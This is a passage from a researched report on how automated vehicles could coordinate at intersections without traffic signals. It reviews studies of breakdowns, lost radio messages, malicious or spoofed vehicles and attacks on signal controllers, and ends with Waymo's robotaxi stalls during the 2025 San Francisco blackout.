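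Roadside sensors could shorten the delay without relying on the crashed vehicle's radio. In *Cooperative Infrastructure Perception*, Ahmad, Shin and colleagues (2022) mounted four lidars at the corners of a busy city junction. Their software located and tracked 30 to 50 vehicles and pedestrians with a delay under 90 milliseconds in 99 percent of cases, on a desktop computer with one graphics processor. A manager would need a little longer to recognize that a vehicle had fallen behind its reservation, but detection within a second seems realistic.

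### The sensors that coordination switches off

The simulated vehicles had to ignore their own sensors inside the junction, because otherwise they would have stopped for planned near-misses, so they did not brake for the wreck either. Coordination had removed the traffic signal and also disabled a second safety layer, the vehicles' sensor-based braking. If that braking had still worked, 90 vehicles probably would not have driven one after another into a visible pile of wrecks.

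Vehicles rely on their sensors again only after they receive the emergency message, so this layer depends on the manager and the radio link. A manager that shut down completely would at least stop granting reservations. A manager that keeps running without detecting the breakdown is more dangerous, because it continues to send vehicles across the blocked tiles and never tells them to use their sensors. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw disables several layers at once.

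*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much working sensors reduce failures. In one of its experiments, the driving software fails at a rate of one in a million when the vehicle detects a hazard correctly and in time, and one in a thousand when it does not. If detection fails once in a thousand hazards, the combined failure rate is about two in a million. A vehicle that ignored its sensors would fail at a rate of one in a thousand, or 500 times as often. These inputs are assumptions, and the manager's plan normally protects a vehicle in a managed junction. But if that plan fails, a vehicle that ignores its sensors has lost the benefit of defence in depth, the use of several layers that can each stop harm the others let through.

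The runs with some human drivers had fewer crashes. Dresner and Stone suggest this was because the lights for those drivers forced the manager to leave more room, and because the simulated humans did not drive blindly into the junction. These runs also had a third of the traffic, which could explain much of the difference. No run combined an unaware manager with automated vehicles that used their sensors throughout, so the experiment cannot show how many of the crashes sensors alone would have prevented.

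### How many fewer crashes would be enough?

Dresner and Stone argue that larger crashes are acceptable if they are rare enough. Suppose that a crash today involves one vehicle and that a crash in the new system involves n vehicles. The total number of crashed vehicles falls only if the number of crashes falls by more than

break-even reduction = 1 − 1/n

At 3.25 vehicles per crash, this is 69 percent, which Dresner and Stone round to 70 percent. At 70 vehicles per crash it is 98.6 percent, and at 90.9 it is 98.9 percent.

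They consider a 70 percent reduction in crashes easy to achieve, since a 2002 report for the US Federal Highway Administration attributed more than 95 percent of accidents to driver error. If automation prevented all of those, the remaining 5 percent of crashes, at 3.23 vehicles each, would leave 84 percent fewer crashed vehicles than today. With no safeguards, the same 5 percent would involve 90.9 vehicles each, producing 4.5 times as many crashed vehicles as today.

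But the safeguards do not have to be perfect. If the manager missed 1 percent of breakdowns, the average at six lanes would rise from 3.23 vehicles to 4.1. On the same assumptions, the benefit would disappear only if the manager missed about 19 percent of them.

A bigger problem is that the calculation counts the elimination of driver error as a benefit of the signal-free intersection, when automated vehicles could eliminate most of it at junctions with traffic lights too. The decision to remove the lights should depend on how automated vehicles would fare with and without them. Dresner and Stone did not simulate the same breakdown at an ordinary signal, where vehicles could keep their sensors on and crossing streams would not be moving at the same time. If a breakdown there involved 1.5 vehicles on average, a signal-free intersection would have to prevent more than half of all breakdowns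 to do as well, but removing signals does not make mechanical failures such as burst tyres less likely.

The calculation also assumes that automation causes no new crashes through software errors or false data. It counts a lost hubcap and a fatal collision equally, and it leaves out pedestrians and cyclists. It treats breakdowns as isolated events, although a power cut such as the San Francisco blackout of 2025 can affect many junctions at once. However, the assumption that each crash today involves only one vehicle makes the new system look worse. If today's crashes involve two, the break-even reduction at 3.25 vehicles per crash is only 38 percent.

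Dresner and Stone acknowledge that they tested only one kind of failure, a dead stop, which they chose because it disrupts traffic as much as possible. They left locked steering, burst tyres, stuck accelerators and failed brakes to later work.

### Keeping room to escape

Refusing new reservations cannot help vehicles already in the junction or too close to stop. *Evasion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles at Intersections* (Au, Fok, Stone and colleagues, 2012) concluded that the original protocol was not fail-safe against mechanical failures, and proposed preparing for a breakdown before letting a vehicle in.

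In their version, the manager has a list of failures whose effects it can predict, such as a burst tyre, a stuck accelerator or a loss of power. When a vehicle requests a reservation, the manager simulates each failure at each moment of the crossing. It then looks for an evasion plan in which every other vehicle either continues as planned or steers in one of seven directions and stops. If it finds plans that cover every case, it reserves the extra tiles they need. Otherwise it refuses the request.

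Au and colleagues tested one case with two small robots. When the first robot stalled in the junction, the second ran into it. With an evasion plan, the second robot turned left and avoided the stalled robot.

The plans require leaving space empty and doing a lot of computing. With eight options per vehicle, three vehicles have 512 possible combinations and ten have more than a billion, although the manager can often stop searching early. The plans may share tiles because Au and colleagues assume that only one failure happens at a time, so a patch of ice that caught two vehicles could make the plans fail. Vehicles must still improvise for failures not on the list. Au and colleagues see no obvious way to prevent collisions after every possible failure, short of letting only one vehicle into the junction at a time. They leave open how much each additional failure on the list would reduce efficiency.

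### Making a lost message cost time instead of a crash

Radio messages get lost much more often than vehicles break down, and the reservation protocol handles most losses well. Each sender acts on the safer assumption about whether its message arrived. A vehicle treats its Request as lost until it gets an answer, so it does not enter without one. A manager treats its Confirm as received and keeps the tiles reserved without waiting for a reply, which Dresner and Stone call implicit acceptance. If the Confirm gets lost, the tiles stay empty for a moment and the vehicle has to send another Request.

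Waiting for the vehicle to acknowledge the Confirm would be more dangerous, though it may seem more careful. If the acknowledgement got lost, the manager would record no reservation for that vehicle and could give the same tiles to another. Both vehicles would then enter with permission.

Implicit acceptance works for messages that give permission but not for those that withdraw it, because a vehicle that misses a withdrawal carries on. The emergency message has this weakness, so the average number of vehicles in a crash at six lanes rose from 1.77 to 3.23 as the share of vehicles receiving it fell from 100 percent to zero.

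*Distributed Algorithm for Collision Avoidance at Road Intersections* (Savic, Schiller and Papatriantafilou, 2017), from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, presents a protocol without a manager in which a missing message makes a car brake. Two cars approach on different roads, and each broadcasts its position, speed and acceleration in a "heartbeat" every 0.1 seconds. While a car can still stop before the junction, it sends an ENTER message with its current lane, its intended lane and its estimated time to the junction. A car that has received the other's ENTER acknowledges it with a heartbeat.

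Once each car has received the other's ENTER message and acknowledgement, both apply the same rule. The car that would reach the junction sooner goes first, and identification numbers settle any tie. The second car slows slightly and waits for an EXIT message, which the first car sends once it has left the junction. If the first car broke down in the junction, it would never send EXIT, so the second car would keep waiting, provided it still had room to stop.

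If an ENTER or an acknowledgement does not arrive when a car expects it, the car starts braking just hard enough to stop before the area where the two paths cross. For a car at speed v and distance d from that area, the braking rate is v²/(2d). At 50 km/h and 50 metres, this is a gentle 1.9 metres per second squared. If the missing message arrives 0.2 seconds later, the car has slowed by only about 0.4 metres per second. If messages keep failing, both cars stop. This protocol is fail-safe, unlike the fail-open protocol of VanMiddlesworth and colleagues.

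The time needed to agree on an order, counted in rounds of 0.1 seconds, is

rounds = 2⌈f/2⌉ + 3

where f is the larger of the two cars' numbers of consecutive missed messages and the brackets mean rounding up. With no losses, the cars need 0.3 seconds. With one or two they need 0.5, and with ten they need 1.3. Savic and colleagues based their estimate of typical losses on General Motors road tests. In the harsher of two environments, with tunnels and bridges, their model has 59 percent of messages arriving at 400 metres. If losses are independent, the average negotiation then takes about four rounds instead of three. A truck blocking the signal would cause longer runs of losses, but the delay stays well below the few seconds it takes to cross unless the blockage is almost permanent.

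Savic and colleagues make several assumptions to reach this result:

- Only two cars compete for the junction.
- Both cars send honest messages with correct contents, and their transmitters always work.
- Each car receives at least one heartbeat before the negotiation starts.
- Every ENTER and EXIT eventually gets through, after any number of failed attempts.
- If the link dies permanently, the cars have other sensors, such as radar or cameras.

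The heartbeat assumption matters because a car that receives no messages cannot tell whether the road is empty or a radio has failed. The protocol keeps cars safe when communication is lost temporarily, but it needs an independent layer to handle a complete loss. Savic and colleagues strongly advise using several technologies that operate independently. The protocol also assumes honesty, so it does not address deliberately false data.

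### Radio as an addition to sensors

A second paper by the same Chalmers team, *Aiding Autonomous Vehicles with Fault-tolerant V2V Communication* (2017), starts with cars that can each cross safely, if slowly, using only their sensors. When the radio works, it overrides the sensor-based crossing routine, but the sensors stay on to detect pedestrians and other surprises. If a car misses more than a fixed number of messages, F, it returns to the sensor-based routine for the rest of that crossing. It also stops transmitting, so the other cars soon miss enough messages to do the same.

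For up to 2F + 2 rounds, some cars may be using radio while others use sensors. With F set at 15, that is 3.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 44 metres, so the cars must start negotiating early enough to allow for it. The team estimates that cars could still use radio in at least 95 percent of crossings with this setting. Keeping the sensors in charge reduces efficiency, since only one car at a time may cross when paths conflict. The team also raises the question of which sensors manufacturers could remove to save money once cars have radio. Removing those the fallback needs would bring back the dependence on messages that the design avoids.

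City radio links are unreliable enough for the fallback to matter. *The Effects of Vehicle-to-Infrastructure Communication Reliability on Performance of Signalized Intersection* (Finkelberg, Petrov and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which 71 to 88 percent of messages arrived in urban areas, even with the antenna on the car's roof. It cites another in which reliability at 300 metres was at most 55 percent for safety uses that cannot tolerate delay. A loss of 45 percent is within the range where VanMiddlesworth and colleagues began to see collisions, although vehicles approaching a small junction would usually be much closer together than 300 metres.

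Finkelberg and colleagues also simulated lost messages at a junction that kept its traffic lights. Vehicles reported their positions by radio once a second, and the controller used the reports to choose which streams got green next. Losing messages significantly increased the average delay, though some streams waited less. The controller could compensate by estimating the missing positions from the vehicles' earlier reports. When losses affected every approach, this brought delays back to about the level of perfect communication.

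A wrong estimate at such a signal wastes green time, but the lights still separate crossing traffic. If the manager of a signal-free intersection made the same mistake, it could send one vehicle onto a tile that another still occupied.

### Planning with uncertain positions and late updates

Even a message that arrives may be out of date. A car at 50 km/h moves about 7 metres in half a second, more than its own length. The dissertation *Safe and Robust Cooperative Algorithm for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* makes existing intersection algorithms resilient to network delay, computing time and limited differences between a vehicle's predicted and actual behaviour.

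In *A Robust Cooperative Vehicle Coordination Framework for Intersection Crossing* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the manager treats each car's position as a range of possibilities instead of a point. Every 0.1 seconds, it plans all the cars' movements for the next 2 seconds and requires the estimated risk of collision between any two to stay below a set limit, 10 percent in the main experiments. When there are too few radio channels for every car to report, the manager gives them to the most urgent cases, such as cars in the middle of the junction or cars with very uncertain positions.

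The simulations included errors in position and motion, and 5 percent of transmissions failed. The table shows results for 20 cars, with the most robust of three earlier methods for comparison. The collision figure is the share of runs with a collision.

| Radio channels | Collisions, new method | Time for all to cross | Collisions, earlier method | Time for all to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.0% | 18.9 s | 7.0% | 32.2 s |
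| 15 | 5.6% | 19.3 s | 8.0% | 33.0 s |
| 10 | 7.0% | 19.9 s | 10.2% | 34.0 s |
| 5 | 9.4% | 20.9 s | 13.8% | 35.2 s |

The new method was safer and faster, but a shortage of channels still nearly doubled its collision rate while adding only 2 seconds to the crossing time. In this design, poor communication mainly reduces safety, whereas in the Chalmers protocol it causes delays. When the cars' reports do not arrive, the manager uses predictions to keep them moving.

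Bai and colleagues also tried much stricter risk limits, together with a method that handles cars in small batches. With 20 cars, they counted 4 collisions in 500 runs at a limit of 1 percent, 2 at 0.1 percent and 3 at 0.01 percent. Their explanation for the last figure is that very strict limits require so much space that the planner may find no acceptable solution. This is plausible, but the difference between 2 and 3 collisions could easily be due to chance.

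Even the best of these results, 2 collisions in 500 runs of 20 cars, is one collision for every 5,000 crossings. At that rate, a junction that served 20,000 vehicles a day would have four collisions a day. Some of these may be near misses, because the method counts a collision whenever the centres of two cars come within 4 metres. The traffic was also very heavy. But the cars followed the manager's instructions, and the simulation had no separate system to brake them when the plan went wrong.

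## Experiments with selfish and malicious vehicles

Breakdowns and lost messages happen by chance, but a driver who wants to go first, or someone who wants to cause a crash, can choose the worst moment and send messages that look normal. They could make a vehicle break the agreed order, misreport its position or intentions, report vehicles that do not exist, or block other vehicles' messages. Digital signatures help keep strangers out by proving which device sent a message, but they do not prove that the message is true.

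### Vehicles that ignore the agreed order

*Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (Pruekprasert, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) simulates four automated cars at a junction with no signals and no manager, one arriving from each road. Each car has its own ranking of which car should go first. Ten times a second, it uses this ranking to predict what the others will do and chooses its acceleration accordingly. The predictions assume a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no car could do better by changing only its own.

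These calculations penalize a car for driving below the speed limit and for coming close to another car on a crossing path. The car that ranks first is penalized for closeness only once the gap shrinks to half a metre. Without this exception, four cautious cars might all wait for one another.

The simulation included four kinds of car:

- Rule-following cars take their ranking from Japanese right-of-way rules.
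- Selfish cars always rank themselves first.
- Intermediate cars start by ranking themselves first, but give way if the others' behaviour makes it necessary.
- Random cars pick an acceleration at random at every step.

Pruekprasert and colleagues ran each combination 1,000 times from a standing start and 1,000 times with cars that could already be moving. They counted a run as congested if two cars with conflicting paths were inside the junction at once.

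| Cars | Collisions, standing start | Collisions, moving start | Congestion, standing start | Congestion, moving start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rule-following | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Three rule-following, one selfish | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Four intermediate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9.4% |
| Three intermediate, one random | 0.4% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 14.3% |

The selfish car caused no collisions. From a standing start, four cars including a selfish one needed slightly less time on average than four rule-following cars, 5.4 seconds instead of 5.7. Pruekprasert and colleagues suggest that a selfish car makes the decision easier for the others, because they have to let it through and then only three cars are left to put in order.

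Selfishness was easier to handle than randomness because it is predictable. Four cars can be ranked in 24 ways. When a car's predictions turn out wrong, it can look for the ranking that best explains what the others just did. If several fit equally well, it uses the one that makes it drive most cautiously. A selfish car behaves as if it ranked first at every step, so a ranking that fits its behaviour once keeps fitting. Japanese rules also give priority to a car already inside the junction, so rule-following cars must wait once the selfish car has pushed in.

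No ranking describes a random car's behavior, and its last move doesn't help predict its next one. In one run, the random car stopped while entering, another car prepared to go, and then the random car started again. The other car gave way in time, but 15 of the 2,000 runs with a random car ended in a collision.

The effects of the selfish car and the random car are hard to compare directly, because the selfish car drove among rule-following cars and the random car among intermediate ones. With moving starts, four intermediate cars produced congestion in 9.4 percent of runs without the random car and 14.3 percent with it, so the random car may have added only about 5 percentage points. The collisions are clearer evidence of its effect, since intermediate cars had none without it.

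Even the random car would probably collide more often on a real street than it did in the simulation. Every simulated car observes the exact position, speed and acceleration of every other car, and turn signals always show the true direction. The cars can brake at 50 metres per second squared, about five times the acceleration of gravity, which stops a car from 60 km/h in less than 3 metres. A real car braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, would need about 17 metres. The selfish car's program also penalized nearly touching another car very heavily, so the experiment did not test a vehicle meant to cause a crash.

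Later work has kept some of these assumptions. *Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making Framework for Considering Malicious Behavior at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) models an automated car facing a possibly malicious vehicle that turns across its path. The vehicles still share their positions and speeds by radio, and each knows how the others value the possible outcomes. A malicious driver would have little reason to provide that information honestly.

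The good result with selfish cars also depends on the other cars watching and giving way. In Dresner and Stone's reservation system, vehicles disregard their own sensors, so they would not brake for a car that entered without a reservation unless the manager sent an emergency message.

### False positions and intentions

False data can cause a crash if it makes a connected car speed up, but usually just delays traffic if it makes the car slow down. In *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, Silwal, Gao and colleagues (2026) simulated nine connected cars in a single lane. When the fifth car received data placing the cars ahead 80 metres farther away than they were, it accelerated and hit the fourth car 53 seconds later. When the data gave the cars ahead a tenth of their real speed, the fifth car slowed down, and the car behind it arrived 3.9 seconds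 late.

Oregon's conflict monitors ignore false reds for the same reason. This reasoning is less reliable inside a signal-free intersection, where a car that slows down may still be on a tile when the next vehicle arrives.

As a safeguard, each car in this simulation calculated a safe acceleration for each of the three cars ahead and used the lowest. This protects against one wrong report, but it failed because the false data changed all three positions by the same amount. Silwal and colleagues also assumed the attack had compromised the car's own sensors, so no independent measurement could reveal the error.

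*Detection of Cyber-Attacks in Collaborative Intersection Control* (Keijzer, Jarmolowitz and Ferrari, 2021) keeps such a measurement and uses it to detect false messages at a junction without signs or signals. Its two cars use "virtual platooning", in which one car follows another as if both were in the same lane, even if they are on crossing roads. The first car broadcasts the acceleration it is about to apply, and the second uses this to keep its distance. In the simulation, an attacker alters this message before it reaches the second car.

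The second car puts the message into a simple physical model of the first car and calculates how their distance and relative speed should change. It compares the result with sensor measurements. Some difference is normal because sensors are noisy and the model is approximate. The detector therefore calculates the largest difference these errors could produce and raises an alarm when the actual difference exceeds it.

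The false data began 0.5 seconds into the simulation. The detector reacted briefly at 0.64 seconds and steadily from 0.82 seconds, when the second car was still about 38 metres from the junction. The cars collided at 4.8 seconds. Travelling at about 10 metres per second, the second car could have stopped in 12.5 metres by braking at 4 metres per second squared. An earlier method from the same research group raised the alarm at 2.73 seconds, with about 20 metres left.

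Keijzer and colleagues prove that the detector never raises a false alarm as long as the noise and modelling errors stay within known limits. But the simulation allows for an error of up to 1 metre per second squared in the model of the first car, so an attacker's false data could pass as ordinary error if it deviates by less than that. The researchers tested only two cars and left the response to an alarm for later work.

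*Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (Ghafouri and Koutsoukos, 2016) shows that false sensor readings can make the system controlling an automated intersection cause a collision or a deadlock, and that a detector can miss some of these dangerous readings. The paper proposes a controller that keeps vehicles apart despite such readings and restricts their movement no more than safety requires. Allowing for every false reading that might go undetected presumably means leaving more space between vehicles, which loses some of the time that coordination saves.

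A detector can also warn people. In a demonstration for the European project *SECREDAS* (2023), a car received false speed data about an object from roadside equipment. The car recognized the problem and sent back a warning, which appeared on a roadside display and on a screen in a second car approaching the junction. This makes the result of a machine check human-legible. But the warning also travels by radio, so a dishonest vehicle might be able to send false alarms.

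### Vehicles that do not exist

In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many vehicles. At a signal-free intersection run by a manager, the false vehicles could reserve tiles and never use them, making real vehicles wait. *Secure Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes the problem as false entries in the coordinator's queue that it cannot tell from real ones. The paper's analysis assumes a maximum number of false vehicles because an attacker has limited equipment and energy.

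Several experiments have tested such attacks on traffic signals that use vehicles' reports to decide which street needs green. Płaczek and Bernas (2016), in *Detection of malicious data in vehicular ad-hoc networks*, simulated a grid of 16 signalized junctions and gave every reported vehicle a trust score. The score falls if a vehicle appears to do any of the following:

- pass another vehicle without leaving its lane;
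- drive through a red light or stop at a green one;
- travel at a speed that does not fit the traffic and signals ahead;
- occupy a place where nearby vehicles' sensors detect nothing.

The controller ignores any vehicle whose score is zero or lower. With all four checks, it rejected 90 percent of the false data and accepted 96 percent of the true data. Average delay was only 1 percent higher than without an attack. Sightings by nearby vehicles were also very accurate on their own. Checking only the order of vehicles, or only their reaction to signals, made little difference to delay.

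The false vehicles in this experiment were easy to recognize because each moved at a constant, randomly chosen speed. False vehicles that appeared to slow down for queues and red lights would pass most of the checks on behaviour. Detection would then depend even more on sightings, which require enough honest vehicles nearby with working sensors.

These results may not apply to an intersection without signals. One of the checks relies on red and green lights, although a manager could compare each vehicle with its reservation. Mistakes would also have different consequences. A signal controller that ignores a real car may keep it waiting, but in a managerless design, a vehicle that ignores a genuine claim could hit the car that sent it.

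In *Resilience-by-design in Adaptive Multi-Agent Traffic Control Systems*, Al Mallah, Halabi and Farooq (2020) tried to limit the effect of false vehicles without identifying them. They first simulated the attack in downtown Montréal, using the city's traffic data. False vehicles added about 23 seconds to the average trip at one busy junction, and 34 seconds when the attack covered three neighbouring ones.

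They then tested coordinated signals on an artificial grid. Ordinary signals that respond to traffic gave an average wait of 154 seconds. Signals that used machine learning to coordinate three junctions reduced this to 102 seconds, but false vehicles raised it to about 200 seconds, about 45 seconds longer than with ordinary signals.

The defence treats the choice of green times as a game against an attacker who picks the most damaging place to add vehicles. The controller counts only part of the traffic reported on each approach, which reduced the time lost under attack by about 48.9 percent. When there was no attack, it made the coordinated signals perform about 25 percent worse, though still better than ordinary signals. Al Mallah and colleagues suggest using the defence only when someone suspects an attack, which would make it depend partly on detection again.

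A signal controller can respond to doubtful reports by counting only half of a reported queue. An intersection manager has less room for compromise. If a reported vehicle might be real, the manager has to keep that vehicle's tiles empty or accept some risk of a collision.

### Blocked messages

An attacker can also flood the radio system with useless messages so that vehicles miss the ones they need. *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact* (Bello, Comert and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 hardware test by Tine and colleagues in which flooding a commercial vehicle radio cut message delivery by 87 percent and suppressed all collision warnings. Bello and colleagues then simulated how such an attack would affect traffic on a South Carolina road with traffic lights at its junctions.

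The signals in the simulation kept their lamps, and human drivers obeyed them more or less as usual, but the automated cars used radio messages about the current phase to decide whether to stop. If a car received no valid message for half a second, it switched to one of two backup policies after another second. It either made a controlled stop before the junction or kept driving, using sensors that could detect other vehicles but did not read the signal.

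The experiments compared each attack with a matching run without one. The 954 completed runs varied the share of automated cars and the kinds of human drivers. Flooding increased red-light running by automated cars by 68 percent when they kept driving. When they made a controlled stop, the increase was 12 percent and not statistically significant. Some of the remaining violations occurred because a car was already too close to the light to stop.

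Ordinary radio traffic caused much of the message loss. As the share of automated cars rose from 10 to 90 percent, the share of signal messages that arrived fell from 61 to 26 percent, because more cars were competing for the same radio channel. The attacker's flooding lowered it further, to about 18 percent. At the same level of message loss, cars ran red lights about equally often whether the cause was an attacker or ordinary radio traffic.

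This is a problem for signal-free intersections, which need nearly every vehicle to have a radio. At a delivery rate of 26 percent, 74 percent of messages are lost, slightly more than the 70 percent loss at which VanMiddlesworth and colleagues saw collisions in their managerless protocol. The rates come from a computer model of the radio channel that still needs checking in the field, and a system designed for this purpose might send fewer messages. But a road authority would have to test the system with the number of vehicles it expects, even if it were not worried about attacks.

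Bello and colleagues also found that near misses, a common measure of safety, could make the attack seem to improve safety at the junction. Flooding reduced near misses between cars in the same lane, mainly because automated cars that did not stop for red lights left shorter queues. Human drivers' temperament had no detectable effect on how much the attack increased red-light running, but aggressive drivers had to brake hard more often when automated cars kept driving.

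The automated cars could have used a camera to detect a red light. Bello and colleagues deliberately modelled cars that relied on radio, but a real car could use both radio and a camera. A signal-free intersection would have no lamps for the camera to detect. Flooding would probably cause a traffic jam under a reservation system, but it could cause crashes under VanMiddlesworth and colleagues' fail-open protocol.

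### The same threats at traffic signals

Traffic signals that rely on vehicles' reports are also easy to manipulate with false data. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) examined I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation that plans green-light times from the positions and speeds vehicles broadcast. In tests at junctions in Arizona and California, I-SIG had reduced total delay by 26.6 percent.

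Chen and colleagues simulated a single car that sent false data with valid signatures. With I-SIG's default settings, this raised total delay by 68.1 percent. Without the attack, delay with I-SIG was 73.4 percent of what it would have been without the system, so the attack made delay 23.4 percent higher than having no system at all (0.734 × 1.681 = 1.234).

One car had so much influence because the roadside computer was too slow to plan more than two stages of the signal sequence ahead. When the researchers had it plan five stages, the increase in delay fell to 11.5 percent if all vehicles had radios. If many vehicles lacked radios, the software also had to estimate how many of those were waiting, and one false report could make it plan for a long queue that did not exist. In a simulation based on an hour of filmed traffic, repeated false reports raised total delay by 133 to 193 percent.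 During one of the resulting jams, 22 percent of vehicles took more than seven minutes for a trip that normally takes half a minute.

The false data affected the order and length of the greens, but the signal hardware still enforced a minimum and maximum green time, and each green still ended with its usual yellow and red clearance. Chen and colleagues recommend checking vehicles' reports against sensors that the attacker cannot easily control, such as the detectors many cities already have under the road at the stop line. Keijzer and colleagues' detector relies on the same principle.

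An attacker might also take over the signal controller itself. In *Green Lights Forever*, Ghena, Beyer and colleagues (2014) tested this with the permission of a road agency in Michigan that ran almost a hundred signals. The agency's radio network had no encryption and used default passwords. After gaining access, the researchers could change the lights at a real junction on command.

The conflict monitor still prevented the most dangerous result, conflicting greens, because its permitted combinations were wired into a circuit board that nobody could change over the network. But it allowed any sequence that was safe in itself, including red in all directions, very short greens, and a series of green lights for the attacker's car.

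The independent layer did not prevent the attack, but it limited the harm mostly to delay. Delay can also be dangerous, for instance if an attacker holds an ambulance at a series of red lights. In Keijzer and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, a false message led directly to a collision. The comparison is only rough, because Chen and colleagues looked for ways to cause congestion, not crashes, and Keijzer and colleagues' cars had no emergency braking. None of these studies tried the same attack on both kinds of junction.

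Protection against accidents does not always protect against attacks. Ghena and colleagues had also examined a full-body scanner whose software could override its electronic safety controls. A random fault would be unlikely to trigger that override, but an attacker could do so deliberately. They conclude that fail-safe circuits must be completely isolated from the controller's software. Newer signal cabinets in which the monitor and controller exchange data may be less isolated if the controller can change the monitor's settings.

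Physical access is another weakness because an intruder who opens the cabinet can remove the monitor. *Understanding the Security of Traffic Signal Infrastructure* (Ning, Zhang and Remias, 2019) found that people with physical or remote access could easily manipulate the signal systems in use. The reassuring result from Michigan therefore applies to attackers who have only network access and to monitors that cannot be changed over the network.

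Attackers can also misuse the fail-safe response. In the Michigan system, an attacker could request conflicting greens at one junction after another, and each monitor would correctly switch its signal to flashing mode. A technician had to visit each cabinet to reset it, so an attacker could disable signals faster than the agency could restore them. The danger would depend on how drivers behave when many signals are flashing at once.

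## What happened on roads when signals were removed or failed

No city appears to have replaced its traffic signals with vehicle coordination. The closest evidence comes from signals that lost power or that cities removed for other reasons. Road users in these cases did not negotiate by radio, so the evidence is more useful for judging what signals contribute than for predicting how well coordination would work in their place.

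### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers there, Fortune reported. Many traffic lights went dark. The conflict monitors in their cabinets could not switch them to flashing red, because that also needs electricity. Drivers had to follow the rule that a dark signal counts as a four-way stop, and police directed traffic at some junctions.

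Waymo runs driverless taxis in the city. Its cars also treat dark signals as four-way stops, but a car may first ask a remote employee to confirm that it should go. The employee advises but does not drive the car, which waits for an answer. Three days after the blackout began, Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. It also acknowledged that a spike in requests for confirmation had created a backlog and added to the congestion.

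The timeline below combines PG&E's account, as reported by Smart Cities Dive (2025), with two documents sent to the state regulator, a filing by Waymo (2026) and the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). SFMTA wrote its comments with the city's police, fire and emergency departments. The last entry comes from the mayor's text messages, published in Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026).

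| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 pm | The main outage begins |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew sent to the substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic and has to move it |
| About 3 pm | The outage peaks, and Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
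| 5:32 pm | Firefighters leave for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives more reports of problem vehicles than at any other time that day |
| 8:24 pm | Waymo's co-chief executive tells the mayor that all the reported locations are clear |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and counted as needing outside help, or about two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both mistook the number of stops for a number of cars. According to Waymo, the car drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of the stops. The company told KQED that its own staff or tow trucks had retrieved cars 62 times.

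Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the number of cars that got stuck at dark signals is unknown. If every stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been about one long stop for every four or five signals crossed, so the real rate must have been lower.

SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 blocked buses or other transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. The agency thinks its count is too low because staff were busy with the emergency, and it cautions that the effects of stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the outage.

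### Which parts failed

When the signals failed, the driving software in most of Waymo's cars apparently kept working. The cars could generally recognize dark signals and identify which rule applied. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo could not help so many cars at once.

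A small shortage of staff can cause long waits. Suppose remote employees can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive. The backlog grows by five a minute, so after half an hour 150 cars are standing in the street waiting for help, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front. By March 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants for some 3,000 vehicles across the country, which works only if few cars need help at the same time. A blackout makes many cars send the same request at once, which is a common-cause failure of the human check.

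The stopped robotaxis also blocked one another, as shown in pictures that Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, points to in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Answering a request from a car at the back of such a jam doesn't help until the car in front has moved. Smith suspects that this is hard to sort out when a company treats each car as independent rather than as part of a larger system.

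Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout knocked out cellular networks, and several experts suspected that the cars had lost contact with remote staff. This is unlikely to have been the main cause of the stops, because Waymo later said that remote staff received an unusually large number of requests from the cars. That could not have happened if most cars had been cut off. Patchy coverage might still have prolonged some stops.

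Accounts also differ on when the trouble started. Waymo told the regulator that its cars had no notable problems with dark signals in the first few hours. But the fire crew at the substation had to move one at about 2:20 pm, and the head of the city's emergency department told a hearing that problems began "almost immediately", as The Voice of San Francisco reported. Both accounts could be true if the early cases were few or had other causes. The city cannot check, because Waymo has kept the location and length of individual stops confidential. Waymo at first withheld the total number too, as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), and released it three weeks later.

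### Was the human check the problem?

Opponents of external safety layers can cite the blackout. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the San Francisco Chronicle that the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been allowed to proceed without the extra layer of human confirmation. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early on out of caution. After the blackout, it began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively" and request confirmation less often.

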